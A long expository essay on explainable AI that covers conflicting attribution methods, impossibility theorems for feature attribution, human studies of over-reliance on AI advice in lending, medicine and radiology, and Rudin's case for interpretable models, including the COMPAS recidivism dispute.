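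They also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that two methods contradict each other only if they are trying to calculate the same quantity. It recommends checking first that they explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that they use the same baseline and treat missing features the same way, and finally how much of the difference comes from limited sampling. The methods conflict only if a difference remains after these checks.

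Agreement between explainers is also weak evidence, since they can share a fault. All five methods in Clark and colleagues' study highlighted a watermark that some of the networks had never learned to use. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model being explained so that explainers agree about it more often. That may be convenient for users, but agreement produced by training doesn't establish that the explanations are correct.

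### Predicting what the target will do next

A faithful explanation should help someone predict the target's answers to new inputs. Researchers increasingly use a language model to make these predictions, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) applies this method to agents in the open-world game Crafter. The language model reads an explanation, proposes changes to the game state that would test it, and predicts how the agent will respond. The researchers then run the agent and compare its behavior with the predictions, so the language model never judges its own accuracy.

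One system's answers to "why" questions scored 0.99 for fluency and 1.00 for relevance, but only 0.08 for faithfulness. Its explanations of the agent's plans scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.15 for faithfulness. Both would have looked excellent if the researchers had only asked a language model to rate their quality.

This test has weaknesses too. The changes to the inputs depend on what each explanation claims, so a cautious explanation may get an easier test. A capable reader might also predict the target well without any explanation, so a fair comparison has to measure how much the explanation adds. And a correct prediction doesn't prove that the reason was right. Someone who wrongly believed that the lender looked at payslips would still predict its decisions correctly as long as payslips and steady incomes went together, so the altered inputs have to include applicants who have one without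 the other.

For language models that explain their own answers, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to identifying what caused an answer. Researchers change each concept in a question, measure how much the answer changes, and compare that effect with how often the model's explanations mention the concept. The paper also describes work by Hase and Potts, who train models to write out reasoning that lets another model predict their answers to altered questions. Because the training aims at prediction, a good prediction score on the same kind of question is less independent evidence that an explanation is true of the model.

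### A limit on what attributions can reveal

An attribution that passes every check on its arithmetic may still be unable to answer the user's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this for a large class of methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in *PNAS* in 2024.

Their theorem covers attributions with two properties. A *complete* attribution adds up to the difference between the target's output and its average output over the baseline:

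Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[ f(X) ]

Here φⱼ is the number for feature j, x is the input, and X is drawn from the baseline. An attribution is *linear* if each feature's number depends only on that feature's own function whenever the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible targets must be rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside the neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

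A user then tries to decide from the attribution alone which of two ways the target behaves nearby, for instance whether its score rises or falls with income. *Specificity* is the chance of a right answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and *sensitivity* is the chance when the second is, each taken for the least favourable target. Whatever rule the user adopts,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

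A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, and always giving the first answer achieves 1 and 0. No rule is guaranteed to do better than such guesses.

Two lenders score people on income alone. Both give an applicant who earns £30,000 a score of 0.5, and both lenders' scores average 0.4 across the people in the baseline. Completeness therefore requires both explanations to attribute +0.1 to income. Yet one lender's score may rise with income around £30,000 while the other's falls, as long as their scores for much richer or poorer people keep the averages equal. The applicant can't tell from "+0.1" whether a pay rise would raise their score.

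The theorem therefore means that, without knowing more about the target, we can't conclude from a positive number that increasing a feature would raise the score, or from a zero that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values couldn't guarantee it. Attributions can answer such questions if the target is known to be linear, for example.

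Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods outside the worst case, on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether each method could tell if increasing a feature would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which focus on the area around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

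Their constructive reply is to ask the target directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, a researcher can try n random values near the present one and see whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a sensitive target with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the neighbourhood and L is a limit on how steeply the output can change. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten of them need about 20,000 queries. But many people have a much narrower question. The applicant who wants to know whether a clean record would get her approved needs only one query, with that entry changed.

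### What this means for an audit

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflicting scores are all attempts to measure faithfulness, but that faithfulness alone doesn't settle what an explanation claims about the model, which inputs bear on that claim, or how to combine the results. Someone has to make these decisions, and the setting can justify some of them. They examined an American bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons in adverse-action notices. The procedure ranks possible lists of a fixed length by their average contribution under a version of the Shapley value. The rules and purpose of the notices supported some of its choices, but its mathematical properties didn't justify the rest.

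If the lender makes these decisions alone, it can choose explanations that are hard to contest. A model's owner can also make post hoc explanations misleading. An auditor should treat the owner's explanations as claims to check, and choose the test before seeing the results. The auditor also needs to run the model that decides real cases, on inputs the owner didn't choose. If the lender says it ignores how long applicants have lived at their address, the auditor can submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in that entry and compare the scores.

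## Whether explanations help people

An explanation can be true of a model and still not help the person who reads it. Researchers have to run experiments with people to find out whether it helps, and they have measured at least four kinds of help.

| What researchers measure | How they could measure it with loan officers |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask officers how clear, useful or trustworthy the explanations are |
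| Simulatability | Ask officers to predict what the model will decide about new applicants |
| Task performance | Count how many of the officers' own decisions turn out to be right |
| Appropriate reliance | Count how often officers accept right advice and reject wrong advice |

A fluent explanation may please a loan officer without helping them predict what the model will decide. Even an officer who can predict the model perfectly may not know which applicants will repay. In *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek describes a study from DARPA's programme in which radiologists saw examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at diagnosing the condition.

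### More accurate, but worse at catching errors

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes/no questions and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong. Because the questions are yes/no, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
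|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 76 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but this is no better than the AI would do alone, and people now catch only 8 of its 20 errors instead of 12. The explanations have made them more likely to agree with any advice, which raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If it answered only 60 of the 100 questions correctly, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy from 72% to 70%.

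*Over-reliance* means accepting too much wrong advice. A single score for appropriate reliance can hide it, because on a yes/no task that score is the same as accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. However, their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the study provided no evidence that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

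### What DARPA's studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the DARPA programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk.

In the results summarised in Turek's slides, people preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that only gave decisions. Improving people's performance was harder, because the task had to be difficult enough for an explanation to help, and the mental effort of interpreting the explanation could itself make people do worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for edge cases.

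The slides give no effect sizes for these conclusions, which cover many tasks and kinds of explanation. The conclusion about wrong advice is the most encouraging, but several of the experiments below found the opposite.

Even so, the programme did far more testing than is usual in the field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* started with 18,254 papers and found 237 relevant ones that mentioned some form of testing with people in the title or abstract. Only 128 of these had evaluated their method with people, and 13 of the 128 didn't report how many took part. Many of the 128 measured satisfaction at best, because they simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

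### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured both satisfaction and simulatability. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and tested five kinds of explanation on two models. One model classified film reviews, and the other used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000.

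In the *forward* test, students studied 16 examples of a model's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new cases. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations and repeated their predictions on the new cases. In the *counterfactual* test, they saw a case and the model's decision on it, then predicted its decision on an altered version of the case. They did this before and after seeing an explanation of the original decision.

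In this design, the model was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't succeed by giving the true answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas the students in the earlier study of anchors could say "I don't know".

When the results of both tests are combined for the census model, the ratings were only weakly related to what students learned. Before the explanations, students correctly predicted about 71% of the model's decisions.

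| Explanation | Change in correct predictions | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points | 5.36 |
| Path to a different decision | +5.3 points | 4.61 |
| Anchors | +5.0 points | 4.99 |
| Most similar stored example | +1.7 points | 4.20 |
| All four combined | +0.3 points | 5.10 |

Only LIME's improvement was statistically significant. The combined explanation had the second-highest rating but the smallest effect. Across both models, stored examples improved predictions on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, but no method clearly helped with the film reviews on both tests. The study was small, and LIME's improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points, so some of the other methods may help too.

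Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe a larger test in which 124 participants predicted 14 decisions by a game-playing agent. Some saw heatmaps of what the agent attended to, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected from each action, some saw both, and some neither. Those who saw both wrote significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who saw neither. But in every group, success at predicting the agent's next move varied widely from one decision to another, and participants didn't seem to improve with practice.

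Language models can't simply replace people in such tests, because they can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns.

### A visible formula and a missed mistake

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for every group, except for one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

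In the first experiment, the people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. They were also slightly more confident in it than people with the hidden eight-feature model were in theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed its predictions no more closely. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would on average have done better by copying the model's predictions than by adjusting them.

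The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices a tenth as high produced the same result, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. These participants had also just predicted the model's output, and the high figure may have influenced their own estimate.

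### People and AI as a team

People who follow an AI too closely lose little accuracy if the AI is much better than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had generally used such an AI. In one, people identified fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help, which was still below the 87% that the AI scored alone.

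Bansal and colleagues instead chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its *confidence*, an estimate of how likely the answer was to be right. Some also saw an explanation, which for the reviews highlighted the most influential words. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, but in the review tasks, copying the AI's answers wasn't enough to earn it.

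| Judging beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the words behind the answer highlighted | 88% |

People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve the results further. Overall results were similar for book reviews and logic questions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes themselves.

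Better explanations didn't solve the problem. When one of the researchers highlighted the most convincing phrases by hand, accuracy was not significantly higher than with automatic highlights. Even so, on beer reviews 70% of people with a version of these hand-picked explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its confidence.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

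Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one of the studies, people classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

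Their result for explanations is an average over very different tasks, participants and designs, so some explanations may have helped while others did harm. There weren't enough studies to test whether the effect depended on the type of AI.

### When a language model writes the explanation

Most of those experiments came before language models were widely used to write explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations on 320 people, who decided whether somebody had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. GPT-4o gave them predictions that were right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and prompt. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

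The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extreme versions used exaggerated and manipulative language, so their effect may not come from persuasiveness alone.

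### Trials with doctors

Doctors have expertise that most online participants lack, so they may be better able to use an explanation. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists were asked to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The explanations named features that dermatologists themselves look for and marked where they were. Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, was 79.9% when the dermatologists had the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also had its explanations.

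The dermatologists improved on average, but individually 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They all saw the explanations in the second round, on the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look, as in the husky-and-wolf experiment.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a less encouraging study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement. The review judged only 15.7% of the studies it included to have a low risk of bias.

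The strongest recent result in favour of explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups. All the groups diagnosed the same 20 patients, one without help and the others with different kinds of advice from GPT-4.

| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
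|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation itself was correct.)

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so these radiologists received better advice. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it was not statistically significant when they kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong. That restriction left fewer cases and removed those where the kind of advice might matter most.

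Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list of five diagnoses, who followed most of it. This supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps doctors identify errors. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning, whose advantage over them seems to come from accepting more right advice. The group that saw the reasoning found the help about as useful as the other groups did, and GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group.

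### Why people accept wrong advice, and what might help

One proposed cause of over-reliance is the effort of checking explanations. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people may skip the check and treat the existence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is right. The DARPA programme's finding about mental effort fits this account. So do Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results for the visible eight-feature formula, which gave people the most to read. The people who saw it were the worst at predicting the model's output, and their price estimates were the least accurate of any group with a model. However, neither result isolates the effect of the effort of checking. Over-reliance isn't inevitable, since *Engaging with AI* (2025) cites a 2023 paper titled *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

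Some explanations also give people nothing to check. A loan officer who reads that missed payments lowered an applicant's score by 0.2 can't tell whether 0.2 is the right amount. If the explanation is instead that she missed payments in March and April, the officer can check her record. Similarly, a doctor who reads that there is a shadow in the left lung can look for it. This kind of explanation can help even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its diagnosis, because the doctor can still judge whether the evidence supports that diagnosis.

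The radiology trial gives this idea some support, with the reservations above. But an explanation that people can follow doesn't always expose a wrong answer. For the logic questions, Bansal and colleagues wrote a plausible argument for every option. People who read an argument for the AI's wrong answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence. An explanation helps people verify an answer only if it includes something they would recognize as false when the answer is wrong.

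Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they saw a model. Those who then saw the formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes than those who didn't. This is promising, but the comparison is with earlier experiments that differed in other ways. In a pilot, people guessed the price of one apartment at a time, seeing the model's prediction after each guess. Those who saw the two-feature formula soon began guessing closer to the model's predictions, so their first answers were no longer independent of it.

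Deciding first can also leave people attached to their own answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. Their confidence rose, but the explanations didn't improve their accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which doctors benefited from suggestions they received before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all from later ones.

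There is more direct evidence that warnings help. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message corrected the model's mistakes more than those who didn't, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers had chosen the unusual apartments themselves, whereas a system in use would have to detect unusual cases.

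Dodge and colleagues tested a more thorough approach, adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews. Users predict what a game-playing agent should do, watch what it does, and write down what happened, why, and what they would change. People who followed this process found more of the agent's reasoning flaws and made fewer mistaken reports than people who had the same explanations but didn't follow the process. The researchers didn't test whether the prediction step alone was enough. The full process takes too long for a loan officer to use on every application, but a lender could use it to decide which kinds of application to trust the model with.

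## Whether to explain a black box or replace it

If the lender's model were simple enough for its loan officers to read, nobody would have to check whether an explanation of it was true. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use such models whenever a decision could seriously harm someone. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) discusses bail, medicine and credit, among other fields. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts these with uses such as online advertising, where a single mistake does little harm.

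### Rudin's argument

If a surrogate agreed with its target on every input, people could use the surrogate and discard the target. If they still need the target, the surrogate must disagree with it on some inputs. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with its target on 10% of inputs, and someone who receives one explanation can't tell whether it is wrong.

A surrogate can also match the target's output while relying on different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Race is correlated with both in her data, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well by predicting an arrest for people who are black. A judge who read that surrogate would wrongly think the model uses race. Rudin would rather call surrogates "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

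She concludes that an explainer gives people little reason to trust a black box and leaves developers with two models to debug instead of one. For high-stakes decisions, developers should use an inherently interpretable model if one is accurate enough.

The first step needs a qualification, because an exact copy can be harder to read than the original. This was true of the single trees that reproduced whole random forests. The claim that people can't tell where a surrogate is wrong is also too strong when they can run the target model. A loan officer, for example, could run both models on the applicant's details and discard the explanation if the outputs differed. But this check wouldn't catch a surrogate that reaches the same output as the target for a different reason, so Rudin's objection about wrong reasons is the more serious of her two.

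Counterfactual explanations avoid both objections, because the lender can check one by running the target again. Rudin complains that the most useful counterfactual is the one the applicant would find easiest to achieve, and neither the applicant nor the lender may know in advance which one that is.

### How accurate readable models are

Rudin's conclusion matters only if readable models are often accurate enough. DARPA's chart implied that they seldom are. Rudin calls this trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data whose features already mean something to people, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, she writes, complex and simple models often don't differ significantly in performance.

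Her main example predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of training cases misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Most tree-learning programs choose one question at a time, so they can miss a better combination. CORELS is guaranteed to find a list of this kind with the lowest possible total, and it took less than a minute on the Broward data.

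The three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use widely. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* imply that COMPAS was right for only 65% of 7,214 defendants, so the data may contain little more for a complicated model to find.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead. She reports that it performed as well as the black boxes, and it won one of the contest's prizes.

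Reading a model can also help people make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Much larger improvements came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them.

Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and all of it dates from 2018 or earlier. Some older results favor black boxes. In Craven and Shavlik's tests of TREPAN, neural networks beat ordinary decision trees on all four tasks, by 3 to 13.5 percentage points. The program that built those trees chose one question at a time, so the best possible trees might have done better.

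An organisation can find out whether an interpretable model would match a black box only by trying a good one on its own data, which takes time and expertise. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her stricter proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

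### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. With limited data, many models can be almost as accurate as the best one yet make different predictions about individuals. Researchers call these models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Suppose the lender's best black box correctly predicts repayment for 85% of past borrowers, and the lender would accept any model above 84%. A neural network, a random forest and many other models might qualify. The larger and more varied the set of acceptable models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one, though even a large set could consist entirely of complicated models.

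One model in the set may approve an applicant whom another would refuse. Rudin considers this variety an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. But if they choose a model that refuses her, the applicant might reasonably ask why they didn't use one that would have approved her.

Surrogates also have Rashomon sets, meaning that many surrogates can imitate the same target almost equally well while relying on different features. This became the central issue in a dispute about COMPAS.

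### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its owner, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County.

ProPublica used data on 6,172 people scored before trial to fit a *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The regression estimated the chance that COMPAS would rate a defendant as medium or high risk instead of low. Its features were race, sex, age group, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

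With the other features equal, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher rating. For example, under the regression's published weights, a black man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no earlier offences and doesn't reoffend has a 26% chance of a higher rating, compared with 18% for a white man with the same features.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, objected that the regression put people into three broad age groups and ignored age differences within each group. To estimate how COMPAS itself uses age, they looked at the lowest scores among defendants of each age. The defendants with these scores should have no criminal history, so age should account for nearly all of their score.

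By this estimate, a 45-year-old's raw score (the number behind the 1-to-10 rating) is almost 0.9 lower than an otherwise similar 25-year-old's, but ProPublica's regression put them in the same age group. According to the 2018 preprint of the article, black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants. A regression that does not account for age differences within a group could therefore attribute some of the effect of age to race.

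Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of age's effect and tested whether race helped to predict the rest of the score. The table gives the typical error of each model's predictions.

| Type of model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

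Including race reduced the error each time, but only by 2% or 3%. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. A good surrogate that uses race doesn't show that COMPAS does, because another surrogate might do as well without it. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes this point more generally about the Rashomon set.

Northpointe had also criticised ProPublica's regressions. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that they were meant to look for a relationship between race and the scores, not to predict who would reoffend. Such a relationship can matter to defendants even if race isn't in the formula. But ProPublica's original article said its test had "isolated the effect of race" from age and other factors, and that claim depends on how the regression handles age.

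ProPublica's other main finding, which doesn't depend on the regression, was that COMPAS's error rates differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion of racial bias, as does *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the federal courts. Rudin and colleagues point out that a model using only age would look as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. This is a good reason to ask whether the measure captures unfairness, but it doesn't change how the errors fell on the two groups.

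Nobody outside the company and its customers can determine what the formula does. Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. One item is about how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could differ by race. They acknowledge that their hypotheses can't be verified. Their reconstruction is also a partial surrogate, so Rudin's warning applies to it too.

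Rudin, Wang and Coker's *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes Northpointe's reply that the equation in its guide for practitioners was "clearly informal". It also reports the company's claim that COMPAS is a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features. If so, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret, and publishing the formula would show how it works without a new model. The paper adds that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

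### Explaining with models that are false in places

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) accepts that surrogates are wrong in places but denies that this makes them useless. He responds to what he calls the rationalisation objection, which holds that surrogates probably don't provide much understanding because they work differently from their targets and sometimes give different outputs. Fleisher replies that many successful scientific models also differ from their targets in these ways.

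The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and never attracted each other. No real gas is like that, but the law is accurate enough in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. Another model explains why vampire bats share food by treating the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

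Fleisher argues that LIME has the same virtues. Its linear formula is simple. It greys out parts of a picture to mark them as unimportant, even if their real influence isn't exactly zero. It also concentrates on small changes to the input, so the patterns it finds are more likely to be ones people can use.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a surrogate must be accurate everywhere to be worth reading, but it is less effective against Rudin's claim that people can't tell where a surrogate is wrong. Physicists know when the ideal gas law stops working, but a person who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it fails. An auditor who can run the target could provide this information by measuring the surrogate's errors on stated kinds of input, as Burger recommends. Under the impossibility theorem, even a correctly calculated SHAP value may not show what a small change to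 the input would do.

Fleisher doesn't defend every surrogate in use. He thinks people should judge surrogates as they judge scientific models, by their predictive power among other things, and allows that successful uses may be rare at present because explainers often give conflicting explanations. He also holds that a lender that owes an applicant reasons must give her the true reasons. It may cite her low income, for example, only if income drove the decision.

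A loan model also differs from a gas in that a lender can replace the model, while physicists can't replace a gas with one that obeys the ideal gas law. Fleisher agrees that there is strong reason to choose the more understandable model when accuracy is comparable, so he and Rudin disagree mainly about cases where it isn't.

### Systems that outsiders can't replace

A defendant can't choose to be assessed by Rudin's three rules instead of the county's risk score. Rudin and colleagues' preprint describes how Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole because of a mistake in his COMPAS form. He noticed the mistake afterwards, but couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. Someone with access to COMPAS could have checked whether it had by correcting the entry and comparing the two scores, without a readable copy of the whole formula.

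Such cases don't contradict Rudin's premises, because her advice is for organisations that build, buy or regulate models. Defendants, journalists and courts have to examine whichever model the organisation chose, but they can learn little without access to it. Rudin and colleagues found a man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, whose COMPAS violence score was 1, the lowest possible. They couldn't tell whether the score came from a typing error or from the formula.

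Long questionnaires make typing errors more likely. Rudin assumes more than 130 entries with a 1% chance of error in each, which would put at least one mistake in about 73% of forms. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objects that most of the 137 items equivant collects are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26, and the same calculation with 26 items gives 23%.

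A readable model doesn't prevent data-entry errors. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple, public scoring system, and the defendant murdered a bystander after being released. But a short form makes it easier to find a mistake and work out its effect.

### Images and language

Rudin's evidence is weakest for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own. She accepts that deep learning performs much better than older methods in computer vision, but argues that researchers can make some of its reasoning readable. Her group's *prototype network* classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. It might match a bird's head, throat and feathers with those of clay-coloured sparrows. The network then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and uses the totals to determine its answer.

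The matches are therefore part of the computation. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But the network's hidden layers still determine which patches count as similar, so a person can see which patches matched without knowing why.

CW-Net, a more recent example, drove almost as well as the planner it was built into. This suggests that adding a readable layer can leave performance almost unchanged in a field where engineers know many of the relevant concepts in advance.

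The company Guide Labs is attempting something more ambitious with language models. Its chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led the study that tested saliency maps by scrambling networks. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that reverse-engineering trained models has produced plausible explanations but not systems that people can reliably understand and steer.

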